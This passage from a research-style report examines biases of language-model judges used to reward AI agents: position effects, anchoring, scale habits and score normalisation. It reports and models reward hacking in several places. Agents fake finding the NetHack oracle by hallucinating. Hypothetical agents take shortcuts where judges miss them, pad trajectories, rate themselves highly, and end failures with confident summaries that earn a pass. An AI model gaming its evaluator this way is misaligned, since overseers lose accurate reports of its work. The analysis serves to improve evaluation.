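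When the task was to maximize the game score, the agents' performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts, whether they learned from the judge's preferences alone or from those preferences combined with the game's own reward.

The result was very different when the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The researchers combined the game's reward of 50 for reaching the oracle with the reward from the judge's preferences. With the original prompt, agents completed the task about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat its corpse and hallucinate. If they then stayed peaceful near another monster, they could see it as the oracle, and the game counted the task as complete. With the reworded prompt, agents learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real oracle.

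The trick exploited a flaw in the game's own check for whether the agent had found the oracle. The judge only compared messages and never made that decision. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the new wording changed the judge's preferences and therefore the reward based on them, and that this reward, combined with the game's own, led to different behaviour. The judge's answers alone probably wouldn't have revealed which prompt would lead to cheating.

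The researchers also changed the prompt's meaning by telling the judge what kind of play to prefer. Compared with a prompt that gave no such guidance, an instruction to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, one to prefer gold led to 106% more gold, and one to prefer going deeper led to 17% more descents. The combat instruction also made the reward model rate messages about attacking the agent's own pet more highly, although the prompt never mentioned pets.

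The judge chose between two messages and never answered a yes–no question about success, so these experiments don't test acquiescence. They also compare only two prompts with similar meanings, so they can't show how often a rewording would change an agent's behaviour. The researchers think the tasks gave different results because many styles of play can earn a high game score, while the oracle task has a much narrower definition of success. If they are right, small changes in wording are riskier for tasks that an agent can complete in only a few ways, especially when one of those ways is a trick.

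## Does it matter where in a long trajectory an error falls?

A judge may notice a mistake in one part of a trajectory and miss the same mistake in another. An agent trained on its scores could then learn where the judge is likely to miss careless work. This effect is easy to confuse with two others. A judge comparing two trajectories may favour the one that comes first in the prompt, and a judge may become less accurate as trajectories get longer, wherever the errors fall. An agent can choose where to be careless and how many steps to take, but it can't control where its trajectory appears in the judge's prompt.

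### The start, the middle and the end

People recalling a list of words do best with words near the start and the end. Psychologists call this the *serial-position effect*. The advantage of early items is *primacy* and the advantage of late items is *recency*, and together they give a U-shaped curve of accuracy against position. In 2023, Liu and others reported a similar curve for language models in *Lost in the Middle*. Models answering questions from a set of documents were most accurate when the relevant information came near the beginning or the end.

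Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a later paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trace the curve to what models have to retrieve during training. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly, but tended to begin with the first words. Models that had to recall only the last few words before a cue recalled the most recent ones best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together showed the U-shaped curve. A Llama model trained the same way still recalled nearly everything, though it began from either end of the list.

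Primacy also depends on how a model processes text. Most language models work in one direction, using only the earlier words to process each word. A model that processes text in both directions showed no primacy. Language models also tend to give the first few tokens a large share of their attention, and primacy disappeared when the researchers disrupted this.

The U-shaped curve doesn't appear in every test. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that it depends on how long the text is relative to the model's context window, the longest input the model can accept. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no such curve in a coding agent. The agent read a 250-line instruction file that told it, among other things, to begin every function with a particular comment. It did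 so in 67.7% of functions when that instruction was at the top of the file, 64.0% when it was in the middle and 61.8% when it was at the bottom. These differences could be due to chance, although the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 6 percentage points.

Judging differs from remembering a fact or following an instruction. A judge doesn't know in advance which step to look for, and can often spot an error only by connecting two distant parts of the trajectory, such as a date in the user's request and a different date in a booking form. A curve for finding one item is therefore weak evidence of how often a judge would make that connection.

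McMillan's data also show where an agent's own lapses fall. The odds that the agent added the comment dropped by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session. Much of the drop came within the first three or four functions, and its size varied greatly between tasks. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the results, so it needs replication. If it holds, a judge that read the start of a session most carefully would be focusing on the part where lapses are rarer.

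### Errors at known steps

To test a judge for serial-position effects, researchers would insert the same error at different steps of a correct trajectory and change nothing else. The closest available experiment varies the error as well as the step. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi scripted a customer-service agent to take the same six steps in every run, ending with a reply to the customer, and put one fault into each of 300 runs. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, had to check every step.

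| Fault | Step | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | 3 | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 3 | 100% |
| Skips the eligibility check | 4 | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 5 | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 6 | 18% |
| None (correct run) | – | 0% |

The judge caught every fault in the middle and missed most of those at the end, the reverse of what a U-shaped curve predicts. But the kind of fault also changes with the step, so invented promises may be harder to spot wherever they fall. The judge flagged one of the four promises every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. A six-step trajectory also has very little middle in which a judge could overlook a fault.

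Judges can also recognise that a trajectory failed without finding the step responsible. *FALAT* (2026) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have made the trajectory succeed. Its method traces how steps depend on one another. It found the decisive step in 46.0% of cases on one set of trajectories and 29.1% on a harder set, beating an earlier specialised method on both. The step is hard to find partly because a mistake's consequences can appear much later. In an example from *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a wrong decision at step 7 shows up only when later steps fail their tests.

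Where an error falls can depend on how "error" is defined. If an agent never issues a refund, the error could be the step where it should have done so or the step where it gave up. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a set of retail tasks in which the labelled error is nearly always the last step, so a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is right 96% of the time. A judge could therefore score well on such a benchmark and still be unable to detect errors in the middle of a trajectory.

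### Longer trajectories

The evidence on length comes from Wang and colleagues, who measured how often judges picked the better of two trajectories from real tool-using agents. These were the pairs discussed earlier in connection with needless actions. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges that compared two trajectories in one prompt declined most steeply, probably because their inputs were twice as long. Reward models, which score each trajectory alone, declined more smoothly.

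The results look different when the researchers measure length in turns:

| Turns | Accuracy of language-model judges | Accuracy of reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

By this measure, language-model judges did better on the longest trajectories than on the shortest, and only the reward models ended up close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks differs between rows. Many of the shortest trajectories come from tasks where no available tool could help, which are hard for reasons unrelated to length. The steep fall above 32,000 tokens must come from few pairs of trajectories, since the longest single trajectory in the benchmark has just under 30,000 tokens and only two long ones together could pass that mark. Very long inputs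 seem to hurt judges' performance, but these results don't establish that each extra step makes it worse.

Length could also affect rewards if judges prefer longer trajectories. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes nine ways to damage a correct trajectory to test whether a judge still prefers the original. One of them adds repeated steps, so the worse trajectory is also longer. However, the paper reports results only for written answers. A small Qwen2.5 judge preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of 40 English judgments and 25% of 40 Hindi ones. This is at most a weak preference for longer answers, but judges' preference for needless steps, described earlier, suggests that it could be stronger for trajectories.

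Andrade and colleagues found that a judge's error rates can differ between agents. The rates could also change during training if an agent's trajectories grow longer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) lists a test of trajectory length with live judges as its planned next step.

### Which trajectory comes first

Order effects in comparisons can be large even when a judge shows little overall preference for either position. KC's judge chose between a good answer and a damaged copy, seeing each pair in both orders. In English, the good answer won only 7 percentage points more often when it came first, but swapping the answers changed the verdict in 37% of pairs. These figures imply that the judge picked the first answer both times in 22% of pairs and the second answer both times in 15%. The two tendencies mostly cancel in the average, but both produce wrong verdicts.

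*Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that whether models favour the first option or later ones depends on how good the options are. An agent's attempts usually improve during training, so a judge's order bias might reverse. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 favoured earlier items quite consistently, but the strength of the effect varied at least fivefold between versions of the test. A correction measured on one prompt may be too large or too small for another.

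Shuffling the order turns this bias into something close to random error, but not every system shuffles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a judge that reads all candidate solutions to a puzzle in a fixed order, and acknowledges that this could systematically favour some of them. If a training system always listed cautious attempts first, a judge with a primacy bias would reward caution. Wang and colleagues showed their judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results, a correction covered in a later section.

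### A shortcut that pays only in the middle

Suppose that training penalizes an agent for effort, and that skipping a check avoids 0.7 points of that penalty. If the judge detects the skipped check, the agent loses 1 point. Suppose also that the judge detects 90% of skipped checks near the start or end of a trajectory and 60% of those in the middle. These numbers are invented, since no experiment has measured how a judge's detection rate varies with position in a trajectory.

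| Where the agent takes the shortcut | Chance that the judge notices | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near the start or end | 90% | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 |
| In the middle | 60% | 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 |
| Anywhere, with an even-handed judge | 75% | 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05 |

Taking the shortcut raises the agent's expected score wherever the judge detects it less than 70% of the time. If half of all steps count as the middle, the uneven judge detects 75% of shortcuts on average, the same as the even-handed one. But training on the uneven judge's scores would teach the agent to take shortcuts in the middle, whereas the even-handed judge would deter them everywhere. A developer who knew only the average detection rate couldn't tell the two judges apart.

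If the judge detects fewer shortcuts in the middle of a trajectory than near the end, group-relative training would can reward the former and penalize the latter. For example, a group might have ten honest attempts that earn 1 point each and ten that include a shortcut in the middle. If the judge detects six of the shortcuts, those six attempts earn 0.7 each and the other four earn 1.7. The attempts with shortcuts then get an average normalized advantage of +0.14, and the honest ones get −0.14. If the shortcuts are near the end and the judge detects nine of the ten, the attempts with shortcuts average −0.43.

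The agent might also learn to move a shortcut away from the end by adding harmless steps after it. This would raise its score overall if the extra steps themselves lower the score by less than 0.1 points. A judge that misses more errors in long trajectories would also reward padding, wherever the shortcut falls.

To learn to cut corners only in the middle of a trajectory, the agent must be able to estimate how far along it is. It can count the steps it has taken but may not be able to predict how many remain. It might instead learn a simpler habit, such as working carefully at the start and when it is about to finish. Training could also fail to find the pattern, because the average gain is small and individual rewards vary a lot.

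### Do judges weigh the ending most?

A judge that notices an error must still decide how much it counts. *Alignment in Time* (2026) summarises the *peak–end rule*, which says that people looking back on an experience rely disproportionately on its most intense moment and its ending. Similarly, in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), people rated each turn of a chatbot conversation and then the whole, and their overall ratings tended to follow their ratings of later turns more closely than those of earlier ones.

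To see what an agent could learn from a judge that followed the rule, suppose a simple version in which each step has a quality from 0 to 10 and the judge averages the worst step and the last one.

| Quality of the five steps | True average | Peak–end score |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 4, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 8 | 4.8 | 6 |

The agent would learn to avoid ending badly, which is often sensible. But after one poor step, further steps that were no worse wouldn't lower its score as long as it finished well. *Alignment in Time* proposes deliberately doing something close to this, by directing a system's limited compute toward recovering from its worst moments and ending well rather than keeping quality even throughout.

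There is no good evidence that language-model judges follow the rule and give most weight to a trajectory's worst moment and its ending. Some of their errors are the opposite of what the rule predicts. Wang and colleagues found that judges often fail to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long trajectory if the earlier turns were helpful and harmless. A judge that followed the rule should have caught these violations. Mohammadi's judge likewise missed most of the invented promises in final replies.

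Developers can lead a judge to emphasize the ending by what they show it and what they ask it to assess. Some success detectors see only the final screenshot. When Mohammadi's judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged runs with hidden faults exactly as often as the same runs without them. When it saw every step but was asked to assess only the reply, it flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the fault-free ones. Asking it to check each step widened the gap to 100 points, so most of the gap came from showing the judge the middle of the trajectory.

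### Scoring in segments

A developer can also split a trajectory into segments and score each one separately. This should help if the judge detects errors best near the start and end of a prompt, because shorter prompts have fewer steps in the middle. Suppose a judge detects 90% of errors in the first five and last five steps of any prompt and 60% elsewhere. If errors are spread evenly over a 30-step trajectory, it detects 70% of them when given the whole trajectory at once and 90% when given three segments of ten steps.

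A judge that scores a trajectory in segments can miss the connection between a mistake and its consequences. *Counsel* (2026) uses the smallest possible segments, single steps, and its judge evaluates each one using only the information the agent had at the time. This prevents a lucky or unlucky result from influencing the verdict, but the judge will probably approve an early decision that looks reasonable and causes trouble twenty steps later.

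The right score for a segment is also harder to establish. In *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians assessed how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Their agreement was 0.64 when they judged the final turn but 0.03 when they labelled individual turns of the same conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers withdrew their analysis of how quality changed from turn to turn. Steps with clear rules, such as checking eligibility before a refund, should be easier to label.

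Scoring a trajectory in segments may also change how order affects the judge. In people, primacy and recency depend partly on whether they update their beliefs as evidence arrives or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that many models differ from people in this respect, and that newer models have stronger positional biases than their predecessors (*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*). By contrast, the order of two answers barely affected the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' audit. But reading a trajectory is more like weighing a sequence of evidence than comparing two answers. Human data are therefore a poor guide to how a judge that gives a running verdict would behave.

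The rule for combining segment scores can matter more than any of this. In the shortcut example, the agent lost 1 point for a noticed shortcut. If the judge deducts that point from one of three segments and the reward is their average, the trajectory loses only a third of a point. The shortcut saves 0.7, so the agent would still gain by taking it in any segment, even if the judge noticed every shortcut. Using the lowest segment score as the reward restores the full penalty, but it also increases the penalty for false alarms. If the judge wrongly penalises 5% of clean segments, about 14% of clean three-segment trajectories would lose a point.

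## How do anchors and scale habits distort numeric rewards?

When a judge scores a long trajectory in segments and can see its earlier scores, those scores may affect the later ones. This is an example of *anchoring*, in which a number or verdict seen earlier influences a later judgment. Even without an earlier number in view, models have habits in how they use a scale, such as overusing certain numbers. Either problem can change the reward for the same behaviour.

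### Anchoring in people and in judges

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were about 25% when the wheel showed 10 and about 45% when it showed 65. One explanation is that people start from the number they have just seen and adjust too little. Researchers have since found anchoring in courtroom sentencing, negotiations and property valuation, even among experts and people who know about the effect.

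Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score similarly pulls a judge's score toward it. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

The researchers used three prompts. The first contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99. The researchers kept this score below the pass mark to match a workflow in which only rejected work is resubmitted, and they didn't tell the judges that it was random. Each model judged every text 100 times with each prompt at each of four randomness settings, for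 a total of 192,000 calls.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 points |

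The table compares the prompt that included a prior score with the one that gave no history. The fall in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, whose rise in passes could also be due to chance. The change in Claude's scores varied widely between texts, and its average has a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25. The fall was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code review.

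Texts that score close to 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could explain some of this. But scores also fell by 0.23 on average when a text's usual score was between 3 and 4.5.

### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

In the wheel experiment, the larger number led to larger estimates, but the size of the prior score hardly affected how GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing. The piece averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision and 4.36 when the prompt also gave a prior score. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response because adding the history changed the score, but it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Llama 3.2 3B partly showed the same pattern, and the two larger Llama models barely reacted in this test.

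GPT-4.1 behaved more like people when it judged a summary. Each extra point of prior score raised its new score by 0.27. On the fitted line, a prior score of 1.0 gives a new score of about 3.4, and a prior score of 3.9 gives about 4.2, close to the 4.25 the summary received with no history. So the threshold pattern doesn't hold even for every text GPT-4.1 judged.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the prior score. The prompt that included it also added an attempt number and changed the layout, and no prompt put an irrelevant number in the same place. The experiment also included no prior scores above the pass mark, so the judges may have been reacting to the fact that the text had already failed. Taking that into account would be reasonable if the earlier score came from a competent evaluator. It counts as a bias only if a judge is supposed to score each text independently, as most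 reward calculations assume.

### Why reasoning and warnings didn't help

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on that summary. In one, they told the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision history.

| Instruction | Score with no history | Score with a prior score | Difference |
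|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard the history | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the score only when there was no history, so the gap between scores with and without history widened. With the warning, the size of the prior score had almost no effect, but its presence still did. The warning also raised the anchored score above the pass mark, so this summary would have passed more often, even though the bias was as large as before.

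The warning worked better when the judge had to choose a category. GPT-4.1 sorted human-labelled business messages into three compliance categories. On 219 of them, adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. With step-by-step reasoning, the label cut accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had got wrong, showing GPT-4.1 the old label cut the share it corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. The warning helped less here, as corrections still fell from 29.7% to 22.5%.

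Brown and colleagues' one-line warning also prevented most of the damage from false notes about success or failure. Warnings may therefore protect verdicts better than they protect numeric scores, but the evidence on scores comes from one model and one text. If the judge doesn't need the earlier score, leaving it out of the prompt avoids the problem.

### Favourite numbers and crowded scales

Part of a judge's preference for particular scores is unrelated to what it is judging. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five open models for random whole numbers within a scoring range. The models favoured some numbers over others, and the preferences varied with the model, the range and the evaluation task described in the prompt.

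Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the responses and criteria fixed and changed only the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5 mini gave the top mark in 78.9% of 2,284 ratings. Many of the responses were correct, so some of those top marks were deserved. But on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it most often gave 7.0 (58.5% of ratings), which is only 80% of the way up the scale. The judge seems to choose a familiar number near the top without adjusting for the scale's actual maximum.

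Changing the scoring range from 0–5 to 6.2–7.2 moved scores by more than 10 points, after conversion to a 100-point scale, for 65% of answers in a mathematics test and 97% of replies to open-ended requests. When the prompt included an instruction to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response, these figures fell to 3% and 72%. Developers are unlikely to use such an odd scale, but switching between ordinary scales also changed scores. Going from 0–5 to 0–1 moved 28% of scores by more than 10 points in an instruction-following test, but only 5% for the open-ended requests.

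How much scores crowd together also depends on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems a score near 10 on a 1-to-10 scale, while two gpt-oss judges used much of the range. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a stronger judge ranked descriptions more accurately than a weaker one but scored them less accurately, because so many of its scores tied.

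Judges can also compress the whole scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Gemini scored the weakest group of essays about 0.6 levels too low and the strongest group about 1.1 levels too low, which narrowed the gap between them by half a level.

### Labels, order and direction

A scoring prompt usually describes what each score means. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed how the prompt presented a five-point scale to five judges. Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 changed 20% to 46% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 37%, and Roman numerals changed 16% to 52%. Reversing the list moved GPT-4o's scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, and its scores agreed slightly better with human ratings than they did with the usual order.

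Some of these scores might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by sending the original prompt twice. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and converted the scores back. GPT-4o mini gave the same score to 90% of summaries when the prompt was repeated, but only 65% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, agreement fell only from 86% to 82%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement was lower with the reversed scale than with the repeated prompt in 34 of 35 combinations. On a ten-point scale, some judges repeated their scores only about 64% of the time, so ordinary inconsistency could account for a good part of the changes that Li and colleagues counted.

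Judges seem less sensitive to the scale and to prior scores when they have something definite to check. Changing the score range had less effect for mathematics than for following instructions, and reversing the scale affected most judges least when they checked a summary's claims against the original article. Prior scores had little effect on code review but a large effect on factual answers, so the pattern is only a tendency. If it carries over to agents, scores for the quality of a travel plan would depend more on the scale than would scores for whether the agent stayed within budget.

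### How a shift changes which attempts pass

If every attempt's score falls by the same amount, the fall cancels out in group-relative training, but it may not when rewards depend on a fixed pass mark. The next table shows the effect of subtracting 0.4 points, roughly GPT-4.1's average fall, from each of four attempts when the pass mark is 4.

| Attempt | Original score | Anchored score | Advantage from scores, either way | Advantage from pass or fail, original | Advantage from pass or fail, anchored |
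|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 4.4 | +1.09 | +0.58 | +1 |
| B | 4.6 | 4.2 | +0.65 | +0.58 | +1 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.8 | −0.22 | +0.58 | −1 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.2 | −1.53 | −1.73 | −1 |

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training encourages attempt C when the anchor is absent and discourages it when the anchor is present. With the anchor, a system that trains the agent to imitate passing attempts would also drop C from its examples.

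### One rounding step can become a strong penalty

Compressing the scale evenly is also harmless in principle. If a judge halves every difference between attempts, the standard deviation halves too, so dividing by it restores the original advantages. Problems arise when the scores fall on only a few values.

If eight attempts all score 8, the agent learns nothing from them. If the judge gives one of them a 7 instead, the mean is 7.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. That attempt's advantage, its difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation, is −2.65.

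| Scores for eight attempts | Advantage of the lowest | Advantage of each 8 | Lowest score minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 8s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven 8s and one 7 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −0.875 |
| Seven 8s and one 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −7 |
| Four 8s and four 7s | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |

A single low score among eight always gets −2.65, whether it is one point below the others or eight. These figures use the standard deviation as *FairJudge* (2026) defines it, dividing by the number of attempts. Dividing by one less than that number, as some statistical formulas do, would give −2.47. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses, does not divide by the standard deviation, so it would penalize a 7 far less than a 0 (last column).

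Such penalties could be common. Suppose eight attempts are equally good and the judge has a 10% chance of giving each one a 7 instead of an 8. In 38% of groups, exactly one attempt gets a 7 and receives the full penalty, even though it is as good as the others. Random 7s mainly slow learning, but if a trait such as an unusual tone in the final report leads the judge to give a 7, training strongly discourages that trait.

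The judge's inconsistency makes this worse. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge score the same trajectories repeatedly, the scores for a single trajectory varied about as much as the scores of different trajectories in the group. Much of what the division amplifies is therefore noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in training image generators, where tiny score differences pushed the model towards extreme images that exploited the reward.

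These results are not inevitable. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recommend films that people had suggested in reply to a request. If the reward is the share of people who named a film, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can give a film that one person in 40 named the same advantage as a film that all 40 named. Li, Jiang and colleagues call this amplification a worst case, not a typical outcome. One training run with this kind of reward became unstable, but another, which limited the length of the lists, did about as well as their preferred method. With yes-or-no rewards, the standard deviation for a group of eight answers with both yes and no rewards is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can't amplify a tiny difference.

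Yes-or-no rewards, however, produce more ties than numeric ones. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and science questions, with a judge checking each response against a list of criteria. Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced ties in all eight settings. Models trained on the 0-to-10 scores did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, although those scores weren't consistently more accurate.

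Another way to break ties is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) do in *Judging the Judges*. If a judge gives a 60% chance to an 8 and a 40% chance to a 7, the reward is based on 7.6. Suppose the eight attempts average 7.9, 7.8, 7.8, 7.7, 7.7, 7.6, 7.6 and 7.4. Rounding would give seven 8s and one 7. With the unrounded scores, the last attempt gets −1.98 instead of −2.65, and the two attempts at 7.6 get −0.60 instead of +0.38. This helps only if the small differences in score reflect differences in quality.

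When a judge's scores crowd together, they can also lose their effect within a combined reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge's score for a model's reasoning with a measure of whether the reasoning leads to a correct result. If the judge gives every attempt the same score, only the second measure can separate the attempts, and the agent learns nothing from the judge about the quality of its reasoning.

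When rewards vary little, training can suffer even if noise isn't amplified. Training usually includes other terms that don't depend on the reward, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that these terms dominate when an agent's attempts at a task earn similar rewards, and the agent's reasoning can drift towards templates that ignore the task. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards improved results in planning, web navigation and other areas. These results don't measure how much harm a judge's crowded scores do, because rewards can also be similar when the attempts were equally good or bad.

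### Where earlier scores enter agent training

A judge can see an earlier score when an agent retries a task and the record of its first attempt stays in the prompt. If a group mixes first attempts with retries, any resulting drop in the retries' scores doesn't cancel out. Suppose four first attempts and four retries are equally good, but the judge gives the first attempts 4.4 and the retries 4.0. The first attempts get an advantage of +1 and the retries −1. The advantages would be the same if the drop were only 0.07 points, because the scores differ in no other way. If the agent can choose whether to ask for a review and try again, it could learn not to ask.

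Scoring step by step creates a similar problem if the judge sees its score for the previous step. Suppose an error takes 2 points off one step's score, and each score moves by 0.27 points for every point of change in the one before, as GPT-4.1's did with the summary. The error then also lowers the next score by about 0.53 points and the one after by 0.14, for a total loss of about 2.7 points. The same error in the last step lowers the total by only 2 points, so the agent has a stronger incentive to avoid errors early on.

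Earlier items can also push scores the other way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that strong facts in a past case made a new case look weaker by comparison, while a recorded approval made a new approval more likely. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and others in which documents received lower relevance scores after highly relevant ones. When an ordinary step follows an excellent one, a judge might therefore mark it down by comparison, even as the high score it gave the excellent step pulls the new score up.

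*AffectOmni* (2026) has a judge score all attempts in one prompt, because scores given separately cluster. But if the judge writes the scores one after another, it can see the earlier ones, which may anchor the later ones. This isn't always harmful, since Marks and Vollberg found that seeing earlier ratings made models' ratings of money more proportional.

A judge's own critique may anchor its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the trained models with the highest average score in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was clearest with the weaker judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. In contrast, Lee and colleagues found that models showed more omission bias when they answered before reasoning. The better order may depend on the judge and the kind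 of bias.

An agent that reviews its own work could also anchor the judge by writing that its result deserves 9 out of 10. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low scores from a supposed earlier evaluation, so their results don't show whether a flattering self-rating would raise the judge's score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, three of the five judges tended to score a response close to the score attached to an example answer when the example's score was between 1 and 4. If self-ratings influence judges in the same way, an agent trained on the judge's scores can learn to rate itself highly.

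## How much of a judge's bias reaches the trained agent?

A judge's bias can pass to an agent only if the judge's error depends on something the agent can change, the agent tries the favoured behaviour during training, and training runs long enough for a small difference in reward to add up. An error that is purely random or shifts every score by the same amount doesn't meet the first condition. The second condition matters because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the agent already produces some of the time, so a judge that favours high self-ratings can't teach them to an agent that never rates itself highly during training.

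### How a small advantage grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out these conditions mathematically for *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their analysis covers training that maximizes reward but limits how far the policy can drift from its starting point. If training finds the best policy within that limit, and all attempts of one kind earn the same average reward, each kind ends up with a share of attempts proportional to

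share before training × e^(k × average reward)

where k is larger when the limit is looser. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes, 20% of ordinary failures and 95% of failures that end with a confident summary. The agent starts with few confident failures.

| k | Successes | Ordinary failures | Confident failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 76% | 4% | 0.37 |
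| 5 | 73% | 8% | 19% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 75% | under 1% | 25% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 0.92 |
| 50 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.94 |

The judge's bias does little harm at first, because the agent raises its reward most by eliminating ordinary failures. Once those are gone, the agent can raise its reward further only by replacing successes with confident failures. The success rate then falls while the average reward keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at the judge's scores would not see the decline.

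The starting share also matters a great deal. If confident failures made up 0.04% of attempts before training, they would make up only about 2% at a k of 50. If the agent never produced one, training would have none to reinforce.

### Training on verdicts with random errors

With yes-or-no verdicts, learning goes in the right direction only if the judge accepts a larger share of successes than of failures. Rad and colleagues call the difference between the two shares J and also calculate how fast the agent's failure rate p changes. In the simplest version of their model,

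change in p per step = −c × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where c sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Learning is slow when the agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

Researchers tested this by training a small Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs. Automatic tests supplied the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped some at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

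| J | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model collapsed when J was only slightly negative. Rad and colleagues also predict that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy and that noise affects only how quickly the model reaches it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models trained on noisy verdicts were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

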